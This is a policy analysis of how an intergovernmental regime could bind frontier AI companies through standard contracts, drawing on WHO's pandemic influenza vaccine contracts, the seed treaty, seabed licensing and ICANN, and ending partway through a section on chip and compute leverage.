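# Binding frontier AI companies through standard contracts in an intergovernmental regime

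## How the World Health Organization binds vaccine makers by contract

Under access and benefit-sharing, whoever controls a resource lets others use it in return for a share of what they make from it. The idea comes from environmental law. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirmed that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources, so a company hoping to turn a plant or a microbe into a product should first get the state's consent and agree on how to divide the gains. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* (Hampton, Eccleston-Turner et al., 2023) explains that in practice this meant bilateral contracts between a state and a user.

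The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, applied the idea to influenza in 2011 with its Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. WHO negotiates with companies itself, starting from a standard contract that it offers on much the same terms to every company of a given kind. A company that wants flu viruses with pandemic potential from WHO's laboratories has to promise vaccines or other help in return. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls this the only functioning global access and benefit-sharing system for public health. A wider system for other pathogens, the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, is still under negotiation. Member states aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

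A group of states might also use the influenza contracts as a template for getting binding promises from the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Whether this would work depends on why vaccine makers sign and on who holds what they get in return.

### From a virus sample to a promise of vaccine

The chain starts in a hospital or clinic, when someone falls ill with a flu virus that differs from the seasonal ones and might therefore spread through a population with no immunity to it. H5N1 bird flu is the usual example. The Framework does not cover seasonal flu. The country's own influenza laboratory takes a sample and sends it to one of a few specialised centres abroad. All these laboratories belong to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network founded in 1952 and coordinated by WHO.

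Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), countries "should" send such samples quickly, "as feasible", and may choose which centre receives them. A country that sends a sample also consents in advance to the centre passing the virus on to outsiders who accept WHO's contract. The main difference from the biodiversity model is that the country's permission is not needed again each time another company wants the strain.

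The centres then adapt the sample for vaccine production. A wild virus often grows poorly in the eggs or cell cultures that manufacturers use, so the centres breed or engineer a version that grows well and still provokes the right immune response. They supply these candidate vaccine viruses on request and must not favour one manufacturer over another.

The contract is called Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2). (SMTA1 covers transfers within the network and carries no duty to share benefits.) According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, each shipment to a recipient outside the network comes with a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA2 in exchange for using the material, and a public online database records where the virus went. Since the notice travels with the virus, a company can apparently receive the material before it has signed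 anything. WHO then has to follow up, using the database to identify the recipients.

For some years a manufacturer could also avoid the contract by having a non-commercial laboratory obtain the virus, do the work and pass on the results. The manufacturer owed nothing because it had never received a sample. In 2019 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, amended the model contract to stop this. Under the new wording, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*, any manufacturer that contracts with a recipient to use the viruses on its behalf, for a commercial product or for regulatory approval, must also sign an SMTA2. WHO declined to tell the outlet whether any company had avoided the contract this way. The amendment did not cover companies that work from a virus's published genetic sequence and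 need no sample.

What a signatory owes depends on what it makes. In the model text that WHO attached to the Framework, a maker of vaccines or antiviral medicines must accept at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine output to WHO, as it produces it;
- reserve at least 10% of that output for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine;
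- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms;
- license it to them, or to WHO, free of royalties.

A footnote to the two vaccine options lets WHO negotiate the 10% figure within a range of 5% to 20%. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic kits, accept one commitment from a separate list. Universities and research institutes also have to sign, but they do not have to offer anything. WHO counts 29 that volunteered something, mostly training.

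Vaccine makers have agreed to less than the menu suggests. Two commitments of 10% each would come to 20% of output. According to the advocacy group KEI's *Article 10 of zero draft Benefit Sharing Opens Source Dividend* (2023), the usual contract commits only 10% in all, with 8% donated and 2% reserved at affordable prices. That 2% is below even the footnote's floor of 5%. KEI also found that no vaccine maker had offered a licence. Companies chose to promise doses and keep their technology, and frontier AI companies may do the same because technology is most of what they have.

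Companies owe nothing under the vaccine commitments until a pandemic begins. From then on, a company that has pledged 10% must give WHO ten of every hundred doses as they are produced, while its paying customers receive theirs. WHO distributes its doses according to public health risk and need. The advantage of pledging a percentage rather than a fixed number of doses is that WHO receives more if the industry grows.

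The Framework also requires manufacturers that use the laboratory network to pay WHO an annual "partnership contribution", whether or not there is a pandemic. These contributions currently total US$28 million a year, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024). The member states set the total at half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. WHO has collected over $350 million this way and spent most of it on laboratories, regulators and pandemic plans in countries where these are weak.

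### Why WHO needed a contract

The PIP Framework is a resolution of the World Health Assembly, not a treaty. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, note that it puts no treaty-level duty on states to share viruses, and most of its language towards them is of the "should" and "urges" kind. It has even less legal force over vaccine companies, which have no seat in the Assembly and had no part in the resolution. In several clauses, the states call on manufacturers to set doses aside for poor countries, but a manufacturer could ignore those clauses.

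A contract avoids this problem. The company signs in its own name and for its own reasons, and it then owes WHO what it promised, whatever the legal standing of the resolution behind the contract. WHO needs no new power over companies, and no parliament has to pass a law. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* reports that lawyers have admired this way of getting binding contracts out of a non-binding framework. The approach is appealing for AI because a treaty that bound companies through the laws of every major state would take years, if states agreed to one at all.

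The partnership contribution rests on the resolution and is not among the SMTA2's commitments. The US National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) describes it as a requirement. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), an article in the journal *Vaccines* by a Sanofi employee and a former employee of the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus, describes the payments as "not obligatory" but adds that most manufacturers make them. The article seems to be right about the law, since a resolution among states cannot by itself put a company in debt. Even so, companies have paid the $350 million over years without a contract requiring it, perhaps because the sums are modest and they expect to need the laboratories again.

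An SMTA2 cannot bind a government. Even when a company has promised to deliver vaccines, the state where its factory is located can still stop the shipments at the border.

### What the companies have pledged

Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, by three WHO staff members (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026), gives the newest count, 17 manufacturers of pandemic vaccine as of July 2026. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* and WHO's web page on the contracts both give 15, which is probably an older figure. The web page also lists 2 makers of diagnostics and 76 research institutions. The total of more than 100 signed agreements in WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* includes those with universities and institutes.

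Two percentages are given for the share of output, and they measure different things. According to the industry article, companies give "up to 15%" of what they produce, counting donations and low-priced doses together. That is the most any single manufacturer has pledged. WHO's figure, about 11% of expected world production, covers the whole scheme. The two are roughly consistent. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that the 17 signatories would make 87% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine, so 11% of world production is roughly 13% of the signatories' output, which is between the usual 10% deal and the 15% maximum.

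In the best case, WHO's staff expect the contracts to provide about 940 million doses over the first twelve months of production, assuming that the world's factories make a little over 8 billion doses in that year. The survey of manufacturers behind that assumption also has a moderate scenario with half the output, which would leave WHO with about 470 million doses. A vaccine against H5N1 would probably take two doses per person, so in the moderate scenario the contracts would protect about 235 million people, a small part of the developing world.

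Nobody knows whether the doses would arrive, because no pandemic has yet triggered the pledges. The last influenza pandemic, in 2009 and 2010, came before the Framework, and the contracts don't apply to coronaviruses such as the one that caused COVID-19. Rawlings and colleagues argue that the vaccine response to COVID-19 would have been fairer if a flu virus had caused it. Their argument has some support, since a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines, only 4% of people in low-income countries had a full course, and no supply contracts existed to change that. But they work for the organisation that runs the scheme, and Hampton and colleagues, who don't, call the celebrations premature. Both sides agree that the scheme is most likely to fail because the contracts are subject to national export rules. During COVID-19, by the industry authors' count, 104 countries banned or limited exports of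 vaccines and their raw materials.

Fifteen years of the PIP Framework are good evidence that companies that make most of the supply of a product will sign this kind of contract. There is no evidence yet on whether they would deliver what it requires.

### The same question for AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are few enough for a group of states to bind by contract as WHO binds vaccine makers. There are fewer of them than there are flu vaccine makers under contract with WHO. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Each has a home state that can give it binding orders, and for nearly all of them that state is the US or China.

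The group of states offering the contract, together with any body they set up to run it, is the regime. It would need an input: something that developers want and that the regime could withhold from those who refuse to sign. In influenza the input is a virus sample. For AI there are four candidates:

- chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run models;
- computing power, or compute, which a developer can rent from a data centre without owning a single chip;
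- data, the text, images and records from which models learn;
- access to markets, meaning permission to sell in a country.

The countries that supply influenza viruses are largely the ones that want the vaccines, and this matters more than any clause in the SMTA2. *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* (Rourke 2019) traces the PIP Framework to developing countries' demands for a fairer share of the vaccines and antivirals that companies made from viruses found on their territory. The demands had force because those countries could stop sending the viruses. Indonesia had been sharing its H5N1 samples but had great difficulty getting the vaccines made from them, and it learned from WHO that WHO had no process for supplying a country directly. In December 2006 it announced that it would send no more samples. Negotiations on what became the Framework began the next year.

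Indonesia lacked access to vaccine but had virus samples it could withhold, and the Framework tends to favor countries in that position. Sending a virus does not entitle a country to doses, which WHO allocates by need. But developing countries get priority, "particularly affected countries", and an affected country is defined as one with laboratory-confirmed cases. A poor country with an outbreak therefore tends to be both a source of the virus and among the first to receive vaccine. However, the next pandemic strain could just as well emerge in a country that makes its own vaccine, such as the United States, where H5N1 has been spreading through dairy farms.

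With AI, there is no reason to expect the states and companies that actually control an input to be the ones that want what the contract would bring. A country without a frontier developer has an obvious interest in a share of the benefits but may control nothing that developers need. A state that could cut developers off from advanced chips may already collect taxes from them at home and have little wish to bargain on anyone else's behalf.

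## Testing whether control of an input will make companies sign

A company offered a benefit-sharing contract will compare what it would lose by signing with what it would lose by refusing. A regime can estimate both before it drafts the contract. If companies would lose little by refusing, better drafting will not get them to sign, and the regime should look for a different input to control.

### The signing rule

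Four quantities are enough for a rough estimate:

- V, the value of the input to the company;
- A, the value of the company's outside option, meaning the best it can do without signing, whether it buys elsewhere, uses a substitute or goes without;
- p, the chance that the regime really withholds the input from a company that refuses;
- C, the cost to the company of the contract's obligations.

A company that signs gets the input and bears the cost, which leaves it with V − C. A company that refuses is betting that the regime won't follow through. If the regime does, the company has to make do with A. If it doesn't, the company gets the full V and owes nothing. On average, refusing is worth pA + (1 − p)V, so signing is at least as good when

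V − C ≥ pA + (1 − p)V

which simplifies to

p(V − A) ≥ C

The left side is the most that the regime can ask for. Suppose that V is 100 and p is 0.5. If the company could get 70 without signing, the regime can ask for obligations costing up to 0.5 × 30 = 15. If the company could get 95 without signing, the limit falls to 2.5, and even a regime that is certain to refuse non-signers can ask for no more than 5. The input is worth the same to the company in both cases, so a designer who looks only at how badly companies need an input will overestimate the leverage it gives.

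A regime also needs to ask for less than the limit, because companies' outside options change. If the limit is 15 and the regime asks for 14, a company has reason to leave once its outside option improves from 70 to 73. If the regime asks for 5, the outside option can rise to 90 before the company would do better without the contract.

The rule assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, but a company that would go bankrupt without the input might accept worse terms than the rule allows. It also assumes that a company that signs is sure to get the input. If a government could still block delivery, signing is worth less.

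C is an expected cost, so some promises are cheaper than they look. If a duty would cost 300 in a pandemic and the chance of a pandemic is one in twenty, it adds only 15 to C at signing. C is also lower if the company expects to get away with breaking its promise. Many signatures can therefore mean either that a contract is attractive or that nobody takes it seriously, and telling which requires knowing the sums paid.

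### Six questions to ask about an input

Nobody can measure V, A or p exactly for an input such as chips or data, but a designer can estimate them roughly by answering six questions. In these questions, "holder" means any state or company, inside or outside the regime, that actually controls the input.

1. Is the input needed? If it only saves a company some time or money, V is no more than the saving.
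2. Is there another source? Stockpiles, copies and substitutes all raise A.
3. Do the holders act together? A single holder that keeps supplying non-signers can raise A for every company.
4. Can one company be refused without harming the rest? If a refusal would also hurt customers or bystanders, the regime will hesitate, and p falls.
5. Is the need recurring? A company that needs the input only once has little reason to keep its promises afterwards.
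6. Do the holders want what the contract yields? Refusing a customer costs a holder money or goodwill, and it will bear that cost only for something it values.

Whether a company needs the input repeatedly affects whether it will keep to the contract after signing. Once it has received the first delivery, it will do what it agreed to if losing future deliveries would hurt it more. If it needs no more deliveries, the regime has to rely on courts or arbitrators to enforce the contract.

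Political scientists have studied similar leverage between states. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) argues that a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic in global finance and communication networks, because new users gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, after an order from the European Union and pressure from the United States, SWIFT disconnected some Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

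A hub keeps outside options poor, so V − A is large. Farrell and Newman's theory also bears on p, because it holds that a state needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. Few states have both, though the United States most often does and the European Union sometimes does. A hundred states could agree on an excellent contract, but if none of them had a hub, they would have nothing to withhold. Farrell and Newman also expect states that fear a chokepoint to look for ways around it, so outside options may improve if a regime often carries out its threat.

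Their cases mostly involve one powerful state putting pressure on another. A benefit-sharing regime is meant to create a commercial relationship that lasts for years, usually on behalf of states that don't control a hub. Three existing regimes, for seeds, the seabed and domain names, have tried something closer to that.

### Seeds: many signatures and little money

Plant breeders look to old varieties and wild relatives of crops for traits such as disease resistance. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, member states and international research centres share seeds and other plant samples through a common pool. The treaty has 155 parties, and the pool covers 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species. Anyone who takes a sample from the pool is supposed to accept a standard contract.

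Signatories choose between two ways of paying (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025*, 2025). A company can agree to pay 0.77% of its sales of any new product that contains material from the pool, which it owes only if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding, for instance with a patent. Or it can pay 0.5% of its sales of all its products of the same crop, whether or not they contain material from the pool.

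The contract has been successful when judged by signatures. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) counts 116,763 contracts by August 2025, or about 17 a day since 2007. They cover more than 7 million samples.

The contracts have raised little money. According to FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025), the treaty's fund had received $824,680 from users of the pool by May 2025, or about $7 per contract. Only six users had paid, and one of them, Nunhems Netherlands, accounted for 89% of that amount. The fund took in $36.9 million altogether, but 90% of that was voluntary contributions from governments and the European Commission, with Norway and Italy giving the most.

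Some of the shortfall comes from the payment terms. Breeding a new variety can take a decade, and a company that leaves its variety open to other breeders owes nothing under the 0.77% option. A member of the treaty also gives companies a very good alternative to signing.

The United States reports about 623,000 samples in storage, one of the largest national totals. When it considered joining the treaty, its government took the view that the common pool doesn't cover transfers inside the country, and it has kept that view since ratifying in 2016. *The Use of the SMTA by the USDA* (Meienberg and Kloppenburg, 2025) reports that gene banks of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ask for the contract when they ship seeds abroad, but not when they ship to a US address, unless they received the sample under the contract themselves. Every large seed company has a US branch, which can receive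 the other samples without signing the contract.

In 2024 these gene banks sent out roughly 180,000 samples, 85% of them to US addresses. Companies took 54% of the sorghum samples and 35% of the soybean samples. Since January 2025 the department has also exempted DNA samples, leaves and other material that can't be planted, even when it sends them abroad.

Meienberg and Kloppenburg write for seed-saving groups that want the loophole closed. They had to infer how many samples went to companies without a contract, because USDA didn't supply the figures they asked for. The policy itself isn't in doubt, since they quote it from the department's own guidance. Their reading of the treaty is stronger than the American one. Under the treaty, members must give access to people and companies under the jurisdiction of "any" member, which would include the member that supplies the seeds, and nearly all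 other members use the contract for domestic transfers. India instead uses a domestic contract with similar duties.

The seed industry draws a different conclusion from the low payments, which is that companies have little reason to pay much for a pool they hardly use. The International Seed Federation surveyed 16 companies with over 60% of world seed sales and found that they had signed fewer than 1,400 of the contracts in 18 years. Meienberg and Kloppenburg reply that companies use the same kind of material but get it from USDA instead. Both arguments are probably partly right. Large companies breed mainly from their own lines, so V is modest. When they do want something from a public collection, they can often get it free, so A is close to V, and C can only be very small.

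Other holders also weaken the pool. Russia, which reports about 200,000 samples, has not joined the treaty. India joined but made only about 26,000 of its 278,000 samples available through the pool. Seeds also multiply, so breeders who have received one packet can grow as much more as they like and may never need to return to the pool.

#### The attempt to fix the seed contract

Members of the treaty began negotiating a better contract in 2013. The draft *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* prepared for their meeting in Lima in November 2025 offers companies a subscription. A subscriber would pay a small percentage of all its seed sales in the crops it chose to cover, wherever the seeds came from. Nobody would then have to prove that a particular tomato contained a particular gene. Companies could still choose to pay product by product, at higher rates.

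Several terms in the draft compensate for seeds being a one-off input. A subscriber could not withdraw for ten years and would go on paying for two years after that. It would then have to take the seeds under a new contract, put them back into the public system or, as a last resort, destroy them. A flow-down clause would cover later recipients by forbidding the transfer of seeds to anyone who hasn't accepted the same contract. FAO could start proceedings on the treaty's behalf, with binding arbitration if talks failed.

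The negotiators had not chosen between the draft's two possible subscription rates, 0.01% and 0.1%. A company with $1 billion in seed sales would pay $100,000 a year at the lower rate and $1 million at the higher one. Under the existing 0.5% option, it would owe $5 million if it took samples of every crop it sold. The draft also gave three options for exempting small companies, with the limit set at $10 million, $15 million or $50 million in sales.

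The subscription would partly solve the American problem, since subscribers would also pay on seeds bred from USDA samples. But it gives companies no new reason to subscribe as long as they can order from USDA without a contract.

The members failed to agree in Lima after 12 years of talks. The meeting's Swiss chair proposed adopting the text and leaving the rates for the next session. The United States, Canada, South Korea, Switzerland and several other European states supported this. India, speaking for Asian developing countries, opposed it, as did groups from Africa, Latin America and the Near East. They objected to the payment structure, the confidentiality clauses and the handling of genetic sequence data, and complained that the text had reached them on the last evening and only in English. Most developing countries had also been uneasy about adding all food crops to the pool, which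 they saw as a matter of national sovereignty.

The states that stood to gain most from the fund rejected the reform of the contract that finances it. They wanted the contract's benefits but thought this version would give them too little for what they gave up. The treaty's governing body decides by consensus, so any of these groups could have blocked the reform alone.

### The seabed: a rival licence

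The seabed beyond national waters has no owner. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its minerals are the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) in Jamaica controls access to them. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the ISA has 172 member states, plus the European Union and a few other members. The United States has never joined the convention.

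A company that wants to look for minerals needs a member state to sponsor it and an exploration contract with the ISA. The contract gives it the sole right to explore an area for 15 years, with possible extensions. In return, the company pays fees, trains people from developing countries and reports on its work every year. A company from a rich country often also hands over part of the area it has surveyed, which the ISA reserves for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. The ISA has about 30 such contracts with some 20 companies, state agencies and governments.

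No one has yet received the larger benefit, a share of mining revenue. The ISA has been writing the rules for commercial mining since 2014. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA's council again failed to finish them in July 2026, with benefit-sharing among the open issues. Negotiations resume in March 2027. Over 40 countries want a moratorium or a pause on seabed mining, while other members are impatient to start. Many contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and blame the missing rules.

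For decades, seabed mining companies had no practical alternative to the international regime. The US could license mining in international waters under its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, but a company that relied on that law would have faced opposition from the rest of the world and had little active support at home. This changed in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to promote seabed mining. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) explains that the US ocean agency, NOAA, then let companies apply for exploration and mining in a single step.

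That March, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had announced its plan to take the American route. Two of its subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts, sponsored by the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga. A third subsidiary, in the United States, applied to NOAA for many of the same areas. The head of the ISA warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

The application has still moved forward. NOAA has certified its exploration part, the first such certification under Trump, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The center is a campaign group and one of two organisations suing NOAA over the decision. In November the company said it expected a ruling on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals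 Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have followed its example. By October 2026 the areas companies had claimed under US law rivalled the areas licensed by the ISA in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

One state outside the regime thus improved every seabed miner's outside option within a few months. An American licence is still worth less than an undisputed international one, because other states may refuse to recognise it and banks may hesitate to lend against it. But the ISA can't offer any right to mine until it finishes its rules, so its delay lowered V at the same time as the United States raised A.

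The ISA has also had trouble refusing anyone. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were keeping to their contracts. The subsidiaries took the ISA to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ruled in July 2026 that the inquiry could go on if the ISA respected their right to due process. Two days later the ISA's council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's contract by five years, after finding that it had met the criteria for renewal. Greenpeace called the extension a dangerous precedent. The inquiry could still lead to sanctions, so the ISA keeps its power to refuse. For now, the same group of companies holds an international contract while seeking an American licence for much of the same seabed.

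The signing rule assumes that a company has to choose between the input and its outside option. The Metals Company has avoided the choice by using separate subsidiaries. The draft seed contract partly remedies this by counting the sales of every company under common control with the signatory. A contract for AI developers would need at least a similar term, and preferably one that makes the whole corporate group choose.

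### Domain names: the contract that held

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company founded in California in 1998, coordinates the system that turns a name like example.com into the address of a computer. Registries keep the master list of names for each ending, and Verisign keeps the one for .com. Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell the names to the public. ICANN's contracts with the registries of .com and other generic endings require them to deal only with registrars that ICANN has accredited. To be accredited, a registrar must sign ICANN's standard contract.

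The current version dates from 2013, with later amendments, and runs for five years at a time. A registrar pays ICANN $4,000 a year, plus a variable share of ICANN's costs and about 20 cents for each year of each registration. It must keep a backup of its customer records with an outside company, submit to audits, act on reports of abuse and follow ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes. It also agrees to obey policies that ICANN later adopts through its consensus process.

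ICANN has more than two thousand accredited registrars, although a few groups each own hundreds of them to catch expiring names. Registries and registrars together pay ICANN roughly $140 million a year, well over a hundred times what the seed contract has raised from users in total.

ICANN can also enforce the contract. In 2007 it ended the accreditation of RegisterFly, a registrar that had neglected its customers until many lost their domain names. GoDaddy took over about 850,000 of RegisterFly's registrations. The next year ICANN ended the accreditation of EstDomains, whose president had a conviction for fraud in Estonia, and another registrar took over its customers. Most customers kept their websites in both cases, which is why ICANN can carry out its threat to end a registrar's accreditation.

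ICANN has been far more reluctant when a refusal would hurt bystanders. In 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN declined, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no power to impose sanctions.

### Why domain names did better

Put to the three regimes, the six questions get these answers:

| | Seeds | Seabed | Domain names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input needed? | Sometimes | Yes, but the ISA can't yet grant a right to mine | Yes, to sell .com and other generic names |
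| Is there another source? | Yes, US gene banks | Yes, a disputed US licence | Only partial ones |
| Do the holders act together? | No | All but the United States | Yes, by contract |
| Can one company be refused without harming the rest? | Yes | Yes, though its sponsoring state loses too | Yes, its customers move to a rival |
| Is the need recurring? | No, seeds multiply | Yes, for as long as a company explores or mines | Yes, with every sale and renewal |
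| Do the holders want what the contract yields? | Yes, but they disagree on the terms | Yes, but they disagree on whether to mine | Yes, the fees pay for ICANN |

The evidence favours the domain-name contract, mainly because registrars have so few alternatives. Rival naming systems exist, but most browsers can't open their addresses without extra software. A company can sell names with country endings such as .de, which ICANN's contract doesn't cover, or become a reseller for an accredited registrar. A reseller still depends on a registrar that has signed, and the contract makes that registrar responsible for the reseller. The registries can't undercut ICANN as USDA undercuts the seed pool, because that would break their own contracts.

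ICANN also asks for very little. Its fee of 20 cents is about 2% of the wholesale price of a .com name, and registrars can pass it on to their customers. Most registrars would lose their business without accreditation, so ICANN could charge much more than it does. A modest improvement in the alternatives therefore wouldn't drive them away.

The more burdensome obligations have been less secure, especially where national law conflicted with them. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, the German registrar EPAG stopped collecting some of the customer details its contract required. ICANN sued in Bonn, and the court refused to order EPAG to collect them. ICANN had already begun to relax its rules on publishing customer data.

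The domain-name contract shows that a regime in a strong position can keep companies signed up for more than 25 years, but not that it could get a large share of what they make. ICANN has never tried to get such a share, and neither the seed treaty nor the ISA has managed to get one.

Timing also helped ICANN. Almost all of today's registrars entered the business after ICANN had written its contract, so they had to sign it to get in. The exception was Network Solutions, which had a monopoly on selling .com names and also ran the .com registry. It disputed ICANN's authority and refused to sign. It agreed to sign in late 1999, after negotiations with the US Department of Commerce, whose agreement with the company was the basis of its monopoly. In return, it got to keep running the registry for several more years. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to Network Solutions in 1999,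 since any contract would come after they had already acquired chips, data and customers.

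## Using chips and computing power as the condition

Frontier AI developers already own or rent many chips but need more every year, so most proposals for conditional access to an AI input start with chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let a company build up a large stock of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight of how it trains its models. A benefit-sharing contract would use the same leverage but require a different commitment in return.

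Belfield points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The goods that nuclear suppliers control for export have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three.

### Who controls the supply of chips

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it running. Servers containing these packages go into a data centre, whose owner uses the computing power or rents it out.

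| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind | Netherlands, United States |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, 72.5% of contract chipmaking | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing power | United States |
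| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of AI computing power | United States, and the country where the data centre stands |

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that foundries need to make the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

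TSMC's share is for the second quarter of 2026 and covers chips of every kind, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of AI processors is higher, since it makes nearly all of those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. The memory shares, which SamMobile (2026) takes from the research firm Counterpoint, are for the same quarter. Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so suppliers can evidently gain or lose share quickly, although South Korea still has over four fifths of the memory market.

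The figure for Nvidia comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Google and Amazon designed most of the remaining chips. Epoch AI also finds that ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five companies in the last row held 63% of AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

The United States is in every row because it claims authority over foreign goods as well as its own. Under its foreign direct product rule, a company abroad needs an American licence to ship certain chips if it made them with American technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this rule still applies worldwide for advanced chips.

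The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory each halt the industry, and none of them is home to a frontier developer. Together they would make a powerful regime, but they are unlikely to withhold chips from American developers if Washington objects, because all three rely on the United States for their defence and for parts of their own chip industries.

### Machines, sold chips and rented compute

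A regime could attach its contract to the lithography machine, to the chip when someone buys it or to the computing power that a developer rents. The six questions have different answers at each point:

| | Lithography machine | Sold chip | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input needed? | Yes, but by chipmakers | Yes | Yes, by developers without data centres of their own |
| Is there another source? | No | Chinese and smuggled chips | Smaller cloud companies, or building |
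| Do the holders act together? | There is only one | Only if governments make them | Only if governments make them |
| Can one company be refused without harming the rest? | No, all of a chipmaker's customers would suffer | Mostly | Not easily, since its users would lose service |
| Is the need recurring? | Yes, for servicing and new machines | Yes, for growth and replacement | Yes, all the time |
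| Do the holders want what the contract yields? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Lithography machines are the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain, but they are the worst place to attach a contract because AI developers don't buy them. A flow-down clause would have to pass from ASML through TSMC, Nvidia and a cloud company to reach the developer. If the developer refused to sign, the regime could only threaten to cut off supplies to TSMC, which also makes the processors for most of the world's smartphones. Controls on machines can hold back a whole country's chip industry but can't target an individual AI developer.

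A chip seller can refuse to supply a single company, but it cannot take back chips it has already delivered, and those chips keep working even if their owner breaks its promises. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, acknowledged this limit in its guidance of 31 May 2026. It told genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the export rules that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

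American law still applies to a chip after it is sold. Under the rule that took effect in November 2026, the owner of a data centre may need a licence to change what its chips do or whom they serve, even if it had no part in the original export. To enforce this, officials have to discover an unlicensed change and then punish the owner. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, the strongest punishment is to refuse the next shipment. They expect the threat to work because AI chips last only three to five years.

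Rented compute gives a regime far more control than chips a developer owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and a cloud company can close an account within minutes. A developer that rents all its compute could lose all of it, including the chips it is already using.

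That threat is also hard to carry out because it is so large. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and a regime that cut off its compute would punish all of them, much as ICANN would have punished ordinary Russians by revoking .ru. A regime could avoid this by cutting off only research and training, which Epoch estimates took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. ChatGPT would keep working, but its successor would be delayed. The cloud company would then need a reliable way to check how customers use compute, and customers would have a strong incentive to disguise training as something else.

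Cloud companies are also reluctant to refuse their largest customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google own stakes in the developers they supply. A cloud company that broke a rental agreement on its own initiative could also be sued for damages. So the rental agreement would have to include the condition from the start, or a government would have to order the cutoff.

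### How much of its compute a developer is still waiting for

Leverage over sold chips depends on how fast a developer is growing. Suppose that its capacity will be g times as large in a year, and that a fraction r of its present chips will wear out in the meantime. The fraction of next year's chips that it has yet to receive is

1 − (1 − r)/g

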